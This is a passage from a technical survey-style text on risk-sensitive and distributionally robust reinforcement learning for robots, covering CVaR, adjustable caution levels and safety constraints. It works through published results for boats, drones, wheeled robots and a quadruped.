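In distributionally robust reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a set of environments around the simulator, and the program looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents this method as a response to the sim-to-real gap. Maximising CVaR is one example, in which the set contains every reweighting of the simulator's outcome probabilities by factors of at most 1/α.

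Other sets can include crashes that the simulator never produced. Suppose the designer lets the adversary move 10 percent of the probability from the best outcomes to a crash. The average for the doorway with the glass door then falls from 9.7 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.7. But the detour also falls, from 6 to 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4, so the robot still drives at the glass. The adversary adds the same crash risk to both routes, so the robot has no more reason to expect a crash at the doorway than on the detour. To give it one, the designer would have to allow larger errors near doors, which requires already suspecting that the simulator is wrong there.

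Unseen outcomes also make these methods hard to train, because training requires knowing how bad those outcomes are. *ORVIT* (2025) notes that earlier methods for learning by interaction relied on special assumptions, such as the existence of fail-states. A fail-state has the worst possible value and the robot can't leave it, so the program can use it as the worst case without exploring further. *ORVIT* aims to do without such assumptions.

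*Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the idea to a simulated boat (an unmanned surface vehicle, or USV) with noisy sensors. The boat had to reach a goal among six obstacles and four vortices. Each episode had one type of sensor noise, and the program, DRIQN, sorted the stored steps by noise type. At each update, it calculated the quantile loss for every type and adjusted the last layer of an IQN critic to reduce the largest loss.

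DRIQN's worst case is the noise type on which the critic predicts returns least accurately, not the one on which the boat crashes most. The method therefore makes the critic's accuracy more even across noise types but doesn't by itself make the boat more cautious. It also accounts only for the noise types in the training data.

Caution came from a separate rule by Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023), in *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, which lowers the CVaR level near obstacles. Zhang and colleagues trained with nine random seeds and tested each critic with and without this rule. These are the percentages of runs at three noise levels, from strongest to weakest:

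| Critic and choice of action | Reached goal (0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2) | Collision (0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| IQN, average return | 37 / 50 / 61 | 57 / 45 / 37 |
| IQN, cautious | 31 / 36 / 46 | 60 / 51 / 38 |
| DRIQN, average return | 42 / 55 / 63 | 55 / 42 / 37 |
| DRIQN, cautious | 30 / 39 / 33 | 50 / 46 / 49 |

The paper's summary reports 13.51 percent more successes and 12.28 percent fewer collisions than the runner-up. Both are relative changes at the strongest noise, and no version of DRIQN achieved both. The success figure comes from choosing by average return, which raised successes from 37 to 42 percent but reduced collisions only from 57 to 55 percent. The collision figure comes from the cautious rule, which reduced collisions from 57 to 50 percent but also reduced successes to 30 percent. No version is close to safe enough for a physical boat.

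With two more types of noise, which imitated faulty sensors, DRIQN again did only slightly better than IQN. Its success rate was 58 percent, compared with 54 percent for IQN, and its collision rate was 41 percent, compared with 44 percent. Zhang and colleagues leave trials on physical boats to future work.

The cautious rule lowered the success rate in all six comparisons and raised the collision rate in five of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise distorting the learned return distributions that the rule relies on. The rule also sets α from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle, so a false reading can make the boat swerve away from open water, and a missed obstacle can make it stop acting cautiously.

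## Setting the level of caution on a moving robot

The right level of caution depends on where the robot is. A low α may stop it from brushing past people in a lobby, but may also stop it from entering a narrow passage it has to use. The best value can also be hard to guess. In the windy grid world described earlier, where the critic had learned only from a light south wind, Schubert and colleagues found that the best fixed α was 0.5 in a strong south wind, 0.1 in a light north wind and 0.9 in a light east wind.

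Training a separate policy for each level of caution would be slow, and the robot would still need a way to switch between them. Researchers have instead let an operator set α on a single policy that takes it as an input, or used a rule to set α at every step from what the robot observes or predicts.

### A policy that takes α as an input

A DSAC policy learns to act at one level of caution, and changing that level requires retraining. Choi and colleagues removed this restriction with *risk-conditioned DSAC* (RC-DSAC), which gives both the actor and the critic α along with the observations.

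The actor needs α because the best action depends on it, and the critic needs it because the return from an action also depends on how the robot drives afterwards. Suppose an action brings the robot to a gap. At α = 1 the robot will then drive through, and at α = 0.1 it will turn back, so the same action has two different return distributions. RC-DSAC's critic outputs a quantile of the return for taking the action now and driving at level α from then on.

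Both networks encode α the way IQN encodes the quantile fraction τ. A layer then converts this encoding into 128 numbers, which multiply the 128 numbers the network has extracted from the observation history. A low α can therefore strengthen some features of the scene and weaken others. In the critic, this layer receives the encodings of α and τ together.

During training, the program draws one α uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode. It runs ten robots at once in copies of the same environment, each with its own start, goal and α. To update the critic, it computes target quantiles as in DSAC, but also gives α to the actor, which chooses the next action, and to the delayed copy of the critic. It then adjusts the actor toward actions with a higher CVaR at that α.

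The α in this update doesn't have to be the one that the robot was using when it recorded the step. If a robot turned left and bumped a chair, the program can use that step to learn about turning left at every level of caution. Choi and colleagues compared a version that always reused the recorded α with one that drew a new α each time it used a step. Averaged over four settings, drawing a new α reduced collisions per episode from 0.95 to 0.64 with the forward wedge of range readings and from 0.44 to 0.26 with the sparse readings. The results below are for the version that drew a new α.

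Because α stays constant during each training episode, the critic learns to predict returns under a constant α. An operator does little harm by lowering α once, such as when the robot enters a lobby, because the predictions for the new level apply from then on. But if a rule changes α every few steps, the predictions rest on a false assumption throughout the run.

### Collisions in simulation and in the office

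Choi and colleagues compared RC-DSAC with plain soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns only averages, and with a risk-neutral policy that takes the size of the collision penalty as an input. These are the average numbers of collisions per episode over 500 simulated episodes:

| Policy | Forward wedge | Sparse readings |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| Adjustable penalty, doubled | 1.58 | 0.81 |
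| DSAC, α = 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 1 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| RC-DSAC, power-law, η = −1.5 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Collisions mostly fall as α falls, as an operator would expect. However, caution accounts for only part of the improvement over SAC. At α = 1, RC-DSAC maximises the average return just as SAC does, yet with sparse readings it had 0.55 collisions compared with SAC's 1.62. This difference is three quarters of the drop from 1.62 to 0.19. Most of the benefit in this setting seems to come from better learning, perhaps because training at many levels of caution gives the networks more varied experience. Each row group comes from a single training run, so luck could also explain some of the improvement.

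With the forward wedge, which matches the physical robot's cameras, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 did not reduce collisions further and reduced the reward by about a tenth. Even the best policy was far from ready for use in a building. It had 0.48 collisions per episode of 1,000 steps (about 140 seconds), or about one every five minutes.

On the 53.7-metre office course, each agent drove once in each direction. SAC hit obstacles three times on the way out and twice on the way back. RC-DSAC had no collisions at its two more cautious settings (α = 0.25 and η = −2) and one at each of its two milder ones (α = 0.75 and η = −1). Four DSAC policies, each trained for a fixed level of caution, had no collisions in eight runs. The DSAC policy with α = 0.25 took 141 and 128 seconds, while every other run took between 104 and 116 seconds.

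RC-DSAC collided less often than DSAC in simulation but more often in the office, though two runs per agent are too few to tell which is safer. The difference between SAC and the distributional policies is larger. SAC collided five times in two runs, while the distributional policies together collided twice in sixteen. But Choi and colleagues did not run RC-DSAC at α = 1 in the office, so the test can't show whether the distributional policies collided less because of caution or better learning.

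### A walking robot that declines to climb

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gave a similar input to the walking policy of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They adapted *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which collects new experience with the current policy and limits how far each update can change it. An ordinary PPO critic predicts the average return from each state. Theirs predicts the quantiles of the return, and a risk measure reduces these to a single value V(s). PPO then scores each action by how much better things turned out than that value predicted:

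r + γV(s′) − V(s)

plus similar terms for later steps, with decreasing weights. With a cautious measure, V is low in any state from which the robot often falls. Stepping toward the edge of a pit therefore lowers an action's score even on an occasion when the robot keeps its balance.

Wang's risk measure sets the policy's level of caution through a parameter, η. During training, the program drew η between −1.5 and 1.5 and gave it to the policy together with the commanded speed and direction. The worst tenth of outcomes gets 59 percent of the weight at η = −1.5, the most cautious setting, and 0.3 percent at η = 1.5, the most risk-seeking one.

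In one simulated test, an operator directed the robot to go down steep stairs, over a 55-centimetre barrier and into an 85-centimetre pit. At the cautious setting, it descended the stairs safely on every attempt but would not climb the barrier or enter the pit. At the risk-seeking setting, it usually got over the barrier, but it fell on the stairs in most attempts and often crashed in the pit. In larger simulated tests, cautious settings led to fewer falls and other early terminations, but the robot followed the commanded speed less closely.

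Adjusting the reward was a poor substitute. One version scaled the reward for following the commanded speed by a factor between 0 and 2, and at 0 the robot learned to stand still. A version with CVaR in place of Wang's measure had clearly lower returns. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to less stable training, because CVaR ignores part of the distribution. Their risk-neutral version scored about the same as ordinary PPO (27.6 against 27.9), so using the distribution did not improve learning here, although it did with RC-DSAC.

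On the physical robot, they commanded the policy to walk up a step at 1.2 metres per second. A refusal means that the robot did not try to climb, and a failure means that it tried without getting up. The counts below follow from the published percentages, which fit eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one. (The paper gives these numbers the other way round.)

| Step and setting | Refused | Failed | Succeeded |
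|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm, cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 cm, neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 cm, risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm, cautious | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 cm, neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 41 cm, risk-seeking | 0 | 7 | 0 |

On the higher step, which the robot never managed to climb, caution replaced nearly all the failures with refusals. This is useful because a navigation program can respond to a refusal by looking for another route. On the lower step, the cautious robot failed slightly more often than the risk-seeking one, possibly because a step needs a committed stride. With eight tries per setting, the difference could be chance, but hesitating in the middle of a manoeuvre can be dangerous.

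The risk input clearly transferred from simulation to the robot, in the sense that adjusting it changed the robot's behaviour in the intended direction. But the best setting was risk-seeking on one step and cautious on the other, so a person had to know which step was which to choose the setting.

### A drone that reads its own predictions

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, automated the choice of caution level on a drone weighing 27.5 grams. The drone measures distances with four lasers (forward, back, left and right) and detects nothing between the beams. At each step, it picks one of four directions and one of three speeds. Their method, ART-IQN, trains an IQN critic in simulation with a new random α for each episode. The network doesn't receive α as an input. During flight, the program applies caution by drawing quantile fractions between 0 and α.

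The program sets α from the spread of the bad half of the predicted returns. If q₁ to q_N are the quantiles for the chosen action in rising order, and m is the median, this spread is

RTV = (2/N) Σ (qᵢ − m)²

where the sum covers the lower half of the quantiles. (The letters stand for right truncated variance.) In open space nearly all outcomes are good, so the lower quantiles lie close to the median and RTV is small. Near an obstacle that may or may not be in the way, some of them fall far below it.

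The program then computes

α = 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and lowers x at every step by the increase in RTV since the step before, using the published step size. Because these changes add up, x always equals its starting value minus the difference between the present RTV and the RTV at take-off. Liu and colleagues describe the rule as forecasting, but α depends only on how the present spread compares with the spread at the start of the flight.

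If the drone takes off with x = 4.6, α starts at 0.99. A rise of 4.6 in RTV lowers α to 0.55, and a rise of 10 lowers it to 0.10. The rule therefore works almost like a switch, because a rise of 10 is small. It happens when the lower quantiles go from matching the median to lying about three points below it, on a scale where the reward is 50 for arriving and −25 for crashing.

It has two weaknesses that follow from the formulas. A drone that takes off in clutter has a high RTV from the beginning, so α stays near 1 in places that are equally cluttered. And if the chosen action is more likely than not to end in a crash, the median outcome is a crash, so the whole lower half of the distribution is the same bad outcome and RTV falls to zero. The program would then set α high when the danger is greatest.

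Liu and colleagues tested each setting in 100 simulated rooms with 12 obstacles:

| Setting | Reached goal (%) | Collision (%) | Flight time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 59 | 17 | 18.5 |
| α = 0.25 | 67 | 25 | 13.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 66 | 28 | 9.5 |
| α = 1 | 57 | 41 | 8.1 |
| ART-IQN | 70 | 15 | 11.8 |

The adaptive drone, ART-IQN, collided about as rarely as the most cautious drone, set at α = 0.1, and flew much faster. ART-IQN ran out of time in 15 rooms, compared with 24 for the drone at α = 0.1. With six obstacles, the advantage was smaller. ART-IQN reached the goal in 77 rooms and collided in 17, while the drone at α = 0.1 reached the goal in 74 and collided in 15.

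Liu and colleagues then flew a physical drone among artificial trees, boards and cylinders in three arrangements, with 15 flights per setting. At α = 1 it crashed on 5 flights, including all three through the hardest arrangement. With α fixed at 0.1 it completed all 15, so a low α was enough to prevent the crashes. ART-IQN, which adjusts α, also completed all 15, and its flights took 15 to 20 percent less time on average than those at 0.1. The team didn't test an intermediate fixed α such as 0.5, which might have been nearly as quick.

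These flights are among the better physical evidence for CVaR, because the policies compared came from the same method and differed only in α. But conditions were favourable, since a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, a laptop ran the policy, and a small drone controlled by velocity commands can stop safely almost anywhere. No setting of α got the drone past a U-shaped obstacle. It stayed in the corner, and more caution can't help when a robot needs to back out and go around.

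### Distance and novelty as signals

Lin and colleagues designed a rule for surface vehicles that lowers α as the nearest obstacle gets closer. They train IQN risk-neutrally and apply the rule once the boat is in use, without using the critic's predictions to set α. The rule is easy for an operator to understand and check, but distance to an obstacle is a poor measure of danger in moving water. The simulated boat's sonar reaches about 10 metres, so if a vortex is carrying the boat toward a rock 12 metres away, the rule leaves α at 1.

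Lin and colleagues report that their planner was safer, faster and more economical in simulation than an ordinary reinforcement-learning planner and two classical methods. They compared whole planners, so their results don't isolate the effect of the distance rule. Later tests with and without the rule are not encouraging. Zhang, Chang and colleagues found a success rate of 92.7 percent both with and without it on an easy marine task, and 74.0 percent with it against 73.3 without it on a hard one. On an indoor drone task, the rule did worse than the best fixed α, with 63.3 percent against 70.2. It also lowered the success rate throughout the earlier tests with noisy sensors, and its gain in the tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues was much smaller than the variation between training runs.

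Schubert and colleagues used a third signal, the novelty of the robot's situation. They set α = e⁻ᵘ, where u is the error of random network distillation divided by its running average. In a familiar state the error is near zero and α is near 1, while u = 2 gives an α of 0.14. They applied this rule in both training and testing. They report that a simulated two-legged robot crossing rough ground failed a quarter as often with this rule as with the risk-neutral policy, and a seventh as often as with policies that kept α fixed. Policies with α fixed at 0.5 and 0.75 earned a higher average return.

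Unlike distance and predicted spread, novelty at least indicates what the critic has not learned. But lowering α is poorly suited to novel situations, because CVaR then relies on the lower tail of a distribution that the critic has had little chance to learn. No value of α kept the agent out of the lava in the grid world when it faced an unfamiliar east wind.

### Lowering α after training

The distance rule assumes that a designer can train a risk-neutral network and add caution later by using only its lower quantiles. Many applications of IQN make the same assumption, because the network can output any quantile. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested this assumption on a simulated boat in 150 layouts of six obstacles and four vortices.

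Lowering α, which asks the network for more caution, made the boat fail more often. The boat reached its goal on 92.7 percent of runs at α = 1, the value used in training, and on 92.0 percent at α = 0.75, but on only 54.7 percent at α = 0.5 and 30.7 percent at α = 0.25. The failure rate at α = 0.25 was roughly nine times the rate at α = 1. Only 1.3 percent of the runs at α = 0.25 ran out of time, so about 68 percent ended in a collision or with the boat outside the permitted area, which the researchers count as a collision.

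At α = 0.25, successful runs took 83 seconds on average instead of 35 but used less energy in total, 76 units instead of 99, so the boat was using about a third of its normal power. This may explain the failures, because a boat with so little thrust can be carried off course by vortices. The published rates don't separate collisions from drifting out of bounds, so it is unclear how often each happened.

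### Why late caution backfires

One cause is that a critic trained risk-neutrally predicts the return from taking an action now and then always choosing the action with the highest average return. If the robot instead chooses cautiously at every step, the critic's predictions are for a policy the robot isn't following.

The earlier delivery robot, which has to choose between a lift and a ramp on half its trips, illustrates the error. A risk-neutral robot takes the lift, so its critic gives the delivery a CVaR of 3.75 at α = 0.4. If another job always returns 2, a robot using this critic with α = 0.4 chooses the delivery. But at the junction the same α makes it take the ramp, which returns only 1. The delivery's true CVaR is therefore 1, and the robot should have taken the other job. A critic trained at α = 0.4 would have given the delivery a CVaR of 1, because the robot would have taken the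 ramp during training.

A second cause is that risk-neutral training corrects overestimated average returns more reliably than overestimated lower quantiles. If the critic overestimates an action's average return, the robot tries the action, gets less than predicted, and the estimate falls. If the critic gets the average right but makes the lower quantiles too high, the robot may never choose the action, which leaves the error uncorrected. When α is then lowered to 0.25, the robot picks the action with the best lower quantiles, which favours actions whose lower quantiles are overestimated. Those actions also lead it into situations it rarely met in training, where the estimates are even less accurate.

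Low α can also reward stalling. At α = 0.2, the narrow gap from the earlier example has a CVaR of −5. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the office robot's step penalty of 0.02, waiting one step before entering is worth 0.99 × (−5) − 0.02 = −4.97, which is better than entering immediately. The comparison is the same at the next step, so the robot never enters. At α = 1, entering is worth 7 and waiting is worth 6.91, so the robot enters immediately. This effect doesn't depend on when the caution was added, and it may partly explain why the DSAC policy with α = 0.25 was so slow in the office. Stalling is more dangerous on moving water, where the robot can drift onto rocks, than on a floor, where it only runs out of time.

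RC-DSAC and ART-IQN, which were trained at many levels of α, generally collided less as α fell. This suggests that training at many levels makes a low α safer, but those robots could also stand still safely, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two explains the result. In either case, a good result at α = 1 doesn't show how the same network will behave at α = 0.25. A designer who wants an adjustable robot should train it at the levels it will use and count its failures at each one.

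### Guarding against the worst weighting

Zhang, Chang and colleagues proposed a different remedy, *preference-augmented IQN* (PAIQN). They treat a level of caution as a set of weights on the quantiles. Equal weights give the average return, while CVaR uses equal weights on the lowest quantiles and zero on the rest. Many other sets of weights are possible, including ones that emphasize the middle or top quantiles.

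During training, the program draws a new random set of weights for each decision and takes the action with the highest weighted average. After about 5,000 steps, the weight on quantile k is

wₖ = (1 − Δ)/K + Δxₖ

where K is the number of quantiles and the xₖ are random shares that add up to 1, with most of the total on a few quantiles. The size of the random part, Δ, is about 1 at step 5,000, 0.1 at step 50,000 and 0.01 at step 500,000. Early in training, a choice may depend almost entirely on one or two quantiles, so the boat visits places that a risk-neutral policy would avoid and learns what happens there. Later choices are nearly risk-neutral.

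The program uses random weights in the same way to choose the next action when it computes the critic's targets. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, this adds an error of at most 2γDΔ to the average return at each update, where D is the width of the range of possible returns. The error therefore goes to zero as Δ does, so the finished network, like ordinary IQN, predicts the returns of risk-neutral driving.

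When the boat is in use, the random weights are gone. For each action, the program finds the weights that give the lowest value, within a limit ρ on how unequal they may be:

Q(s,a) = min Σ wₖqₖ subject to Σ wₖ ln(Kwₖ) ≤ ρ

The sum in the constraint is zero for equal weights and grows as the weights concentrate on fewer quantiles. The solution gives each quantile a weight proportional to exp(−λqₖ), the same exponential weighting as in the entropic measure, and the program searches for the λ at which the sum reaches the limit. This takes about 12 milliseconds. The boat then chooses the action with the highest worst-case value.

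The "worst-case" value is less cautious than its name suggests. For small ρ, it is approximately the average return minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. On the marine task, ρ is 0.005, so the value is about a tenth of a standard deviation below the average. For the narrow gap, this ρ raises the weight on a crash from 0.10 to 0.13 and gives a value of about 6.1, the same as CVaR at α = 0.76. By comparison, if returns are normally distributed, CVaR at α = 0.25 is nearly 1.3 standard deviations below the average.

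These are the success rates in percent on the easy task and on a hard one with ten obstacles and eight vortices:

| Choice of action in use | IQN, easy | PAIQN, easy | IQN, hard | PAIQN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 30.7 | 8.7 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| α = 0.5 | 54.7 | 94.7 | 43.3 | 82.7 |
| α = 0.75 | 92.0 | 96.7 | 67.3 | 81.3 |
| α = 1 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| α from obstacle distance | 92.7 | 96.7 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
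| α from RTV | 89.3 | 96.0 | 65.3 | 72.0 |
| Worst weighting within ρ | – | 97.3 | – | 86.7 |

Most of PAIQN's advantage comes from its varied training, which raised the success rate on the hard task at α = 1 from 73.3 to 82.7 percent. The worst-case rule then raised it to 86.7 percent, but this is a difference of six successes in 150 runs and could be chance. The varied training also made the network usable at α = 0.5, where IQN's performance had already deteriorated badly.

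At α = 0.25, PAIQN did even worse than IQN. Its collision rate on the easy task was 88.0 percent, and the few successful runs took 146 seconds. Zhang, Chang and colleagues attribute this to CVaR discarding three quarters of the distribution. The mismatch between training and use probably contributes too, since PAIQN's random preferences had almost disappeared by late in training. Brief exposure to varied preferences did not make it safe to add strong caution afterwards.

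The indoor task used a simulated version of the four-laser drone and an IQN trained with a random α in each episode. PAIQN reached the goal on 84.3 percent of runs, compared with 70.2 percent for IQN at its best fixed α of 0.5. PAIQN's collision rate was 7.0 percent, no lower than IQN's 6.2 percent. It succeeded more often because fewer runs ended without either arrival or collision, about 9 percent compared with 24 percent for IQN. The limit ρ was only 0.0001, so the program subtracted little more than a hundredth of a standard deviation and the drone was practically risk-neutral.

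All of these results come from simulation. Zhang, Chang and colleagues chose ρ on separate simulated scenarios and then kept it fixed. They leave tests on physical robots to future work. A team with a physical boat would need another way to choose ρ, because it can't use scenarios from the same simulator to work out how much to adjust the weights for that simulator's errors.

### Choosing α for a planner trained on recordings

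*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) applies adjustable caution to *offline* learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and never tries actions itself. A *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into realistic data in small steps, generates a plan of the next 32 states. A distributional critic predicts the returns the plan could lead to, and at each generation step the program nudges the plan toward a higher CVaR. A separate network converts the planned states into actions. The user picks α when the planner runs.

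Lowering RS-Diffuser's α after training had the intended effect on a simulated running robot with penalties for excessive speed. Going from α = 0.2 to 0.05 raised the average return of the worst tenth of episodes from 271 to 305 and lowered the overall average from 452 to 408. The diffusion model may help by keeping plans close to recorded behaviour, so that a cautious setting can't lead the robot far into unfamiliar situations. The changes are modest compared with the variation between training runs, around 20 to 30 points, and Gong tested only in simulation. When a four-legged robot had to travel past a hazardous region, it still spent an average of 269 steps per episode inside the region with RS-Diffuser, slightly fewer than the 292 with the next-best method.

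## Safety constraints that allow for simulator error

Lowering α makes a robot more careful, but the operator still doesn't know how often it will crash. With a safety constraint, the operator sets a limit, such as 0.2 collisions per run, and the program looks for the policy with the highest return within that limit. However, the program checks the limit in simulation, and a policy that just meets it there can exceed it on a physical floor with slightly less grip. Several researchers have therefore built an allowance for simulator error into the constraint.

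### A collision price that adjusts itself

Many programs solve a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) by charging the policy a price for its costs and changing the price during training. They look for a solution to

max over π, min over ν ≥ 0 of J(π) − ν(C(π) − d)

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, C(π) its expected cost and d the budget. The price ν is a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each update of the policy, the program changes ν to

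max(0, ν + η(C(π) − d))

where η sets the size of the change. The price therefore rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is under it.

Suppose the program could choose only between the office robot's two policies from the test with sparse readings. The risk-neutral policy scored 491.8 points with 1.62 collisions per episode, and the cautious one scored 487.8 with 0.19. The collision penalty ν starts at zero, so the program first selects the risk-neutral policy. With a limit of 0.2 collisions per episode and η = 0.1, ν then rises by 0.1 × (1.62 − 0.2) = 0.142 per update. The cautious policy scores 4 points less but has 1.43 fewer collisions, so it becomes the better choice once ν exceeds 4/1.43, or about 2.80, which happens after 20 updates. A designer who sets a fixed collision penalty has to guess this threshold in advance.

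After the switch, the cost is slightly under budget and ν falls by 0.001 per update. About 43 updates later, ν drops below 2.80 and the program goes back to the risk-neutral policy for one update. The average over training meets the budget, but a designer who saves the policy during that update gets one with 1.62 collisions per episode. Neural networks change more gradually, but their costs can also swing around the budget, so the saved policy needs its own test.

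To estimate C(π), the program trains a *cost critic*, which predicts future costs in the same way that the ordinary critic predicts future rewards. Two solvers described by As and colleagues need no multiplier. CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimization) shifts the policy toward lower cost when the estimated cost exceeds the budget, and toward higher return otherwise. Sauté RL gives the policy a running total of its costs as an extra input and penalises the reward once that total passes the budget, so the budget applies to each run instead of to the average over runs.

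### Limiting the cost of the worst runs

A robot that collides once in each of 20 runs out of 100 meets an average budget of 0.2 collisions per run. So does a robot that collides 20 times in one run out of 100, perhaps because it gets wedged against a shelf. The CVaR of cost at α = 0.1, the average cost over the worst tenth of runs, is 1 for the first robot and 2 for the second.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), constrains this CVaR instead of the average. Its cost critic learns the mean m and the standard deviation s of the total cost and treats the distribution as a bell curve, for which

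CVaR_α = m + s × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹(α) the normal quantile at α. At α = 0.1, this is m + 1.75s. The multiplier then rises while the CVaR exceeds the budget.

The bell curve is a crude approximation for collisions. For the robot with scattered single collisions, s is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.90, a little below the true value of 1. For the robot that gets wedged, s is 1.99 and the formula gives 3.7, when the true value is 2. A later version of WCSAC learns the quantiles of the cost with an implicit quantile network, so it doesn't assume a bell curve, but it still needs enough bad runs to learn from.

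Unlike maximising the CVaR of return, limiting the CVaR of cost doesn't make a robot avoid slow corridors, because the cost measures only harm. The reweighting result for CVaR still holds, so if a policy's cost CVaR at α = 0.1 is within budget in simulation, its average cost is within budget in any building where no run is more than ten times as likely as in simulation. This guarantee doesn't cover crashes that the simulator never produces.

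Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, tried to get a similar effect without a separate cost network. They trained a quantile critic with the loss

0.9 × quantile loss + 0.1 × (CVaR of cost − limit)²

so the CVaR is a penalty rather than a constraint. They estimated it from the costs stored during training. In their *reach-avoid* task, a simulated two-wheeled robot had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it could among ten obstacles and ten zones that it was supposed to avoid. Over 100 test episodes, it reached 448 goals, compared with 329 for a version that penalised the average cost and 239 for a plain quantile critic.

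The robot did not become safer in absolute terms. The average violation cost was 0.05 with the CVaR penalty, 0.06 with the average-cost penalty and 0.05 with neither. The robot reached 448 goals whether α was 0.1 or 0.05. The published loss suggests that the penalty can't guide training, because it depends on recorded costs, which don't change when the network's weights are adjusted. The extra goals may have another cause, such as luck in training.

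### Averages that hide a wet floor

A policy can meet a budget on average over randomized simulators and still exceed it in a particular building. For instance, if half the simulated floors are dry and half are wet, a policy that has an expected cost of 1 on dry floors and 9 on wet ones meets a budget of 5 on average but exceeds it in a building with wet floors.

Even a set of simulators that are all nearly right can produce an unsafe policy. An example by As and colleagues proves this. The limit on safety cost is 5. In every simulator, a fast route has a safety cost of 5.0 and a slow route has one of 4.9, but in the real building each is 0.1 higher. Training picks the fast route because it earns more reward and exactly meets the limit, so the robot exceeds the limit at 5.1. The slow route would have been safe at 5.0. Whenever extra risk earns extra reward, training raises the safety cost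 to the limit and leaves no margin for simulator error.

A designer could train with a smaller budget. In tests by As and colleagues on a physical remote-controlled car, training budgets of 7.5 and 0 reduced costs on the car, but the costs still exceeded the limit. With a budget of 0, their multiplier method didn't converge to a policy that met the limit even in training. A smaller budget also adds the same margin everywhere, although a simulator is usually more accurate for slow driving on open floor than for hard braking.

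### Robust CMDPs and RAMU

In a *robust CMDP*, the policy has to stay within budget under every model in a chosen set. Each model is one version of how the robot and its surroundings respond to actions. A policy with a cost of 9 on wet floors would fail. Training is difficult because it must keep finding the worst model, and the worst model for reward may not be the worst for cost. For example, the robot might be slowest on thick carpet but crash most on a wet floor.

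Queeney and Benosman replaced this search with a weighted average in RAMU, short for risk-averse model uncertainty. Their cost critic learns

Q(s,a) = c + γ ρ(E[Q(S′,A′)])

where E averages over chance events within one model and ρ is a coherent risk measure, such as CVaR or Wang's, applied across models. The robot therefore treats chance neutrally and ignorance cautiously.

RAMU needs only one training environment. For every recorded move, it makes five altered copies, scaling the change in each part of the state up or down by up to 20 percent. If the robot rolled 10 centimetres toward a cabinet, it rolls between 8 and 12 centimetres in each copy. RAMU then estimates the future cost from each copy and weights the estimates by rank. With Wang's measure at the setting used in the main experiments, the copy with the highest estimate gets 46 percent of the weight, and the others get 23, 15,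 10 and 6 percent in descending order. If the five estimates are 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, RAMU trains the critic on a value of 0.48 instead of their average, 0.30.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to meeting the budget under the worst reweighting of the models that ρ allows. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the models represent the simulator's real errors. For example, stretching a move by 20 percent cannot reproduce the litter boat's thrusters, which kept pushing the wrong way after a command to reverse. The method also draws a new model at every step, as if a floor could be slippery for one step and dry for the next, so its pessimism builds up over a run, as dynamic CVaR's does.

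They tested RAMU on five simulated balancing and walking tasks, with five trainings per method, and altered the test environments in ways such as changing physical parameters. The results compare it with ordinary CMDP training, with domain randomization, and with an adversary that sometimes took over the robot's actions during training:

| Training | Policies within budget (%) | Cost relative to ordinary training | Reward relative to ordinary training |
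|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CMDP | 51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, plain average over models | 74 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| RAMU, cautious | 80 | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Randomizing the parameter varied in the test | 76 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Randomizing a different parameter | 55 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary | 82 | 0.48 | 1.05 |

Training on altered transitions accounted for most of RAMU's gain, raising the share of safe policies from 51 to 74 percent. Risk aversion across the models added another 6 points. Domain randomization barely helped when it varied the wrong parameter, as usually happens when a team doesn't know what its simulator gets wrong.

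### SPiDR step by step

SPiDR, the method by As and colleagues, keeps ordinary domain randomization and changes only the cost. At each step of a simulated run, the program does the following:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the run's own simulator computes the next state, reward and cost c.
2. The program computes the next state again from the same state and action, under n other randomly drawn sets of physical parameters.
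3. It takes the variance of these n predictions for each part of the state and adds the variances up. The sum, v, measures how much the simulators disagree.
4. It records c + λv as the cost, where the designer chooses λ, and continues from the next state computed in the first step.

Any CMDP solver can then train the policy on the recorded costs with the original budget.

For example, suppose a delivery robot travelling at 3 metres per second brakes as hard as it can on floors with friction coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. After 0.1 seconds, its speed is 2.80, 2.61 or 2.41 metres per second, so their variance, v, is about 0.026. If it brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, all three floors provide enough grip, so the three speeds are equal and v is zero. The penalty therefore teaches the robot to slow down early, which is sensible when it doesn't know how slippery the floor is.

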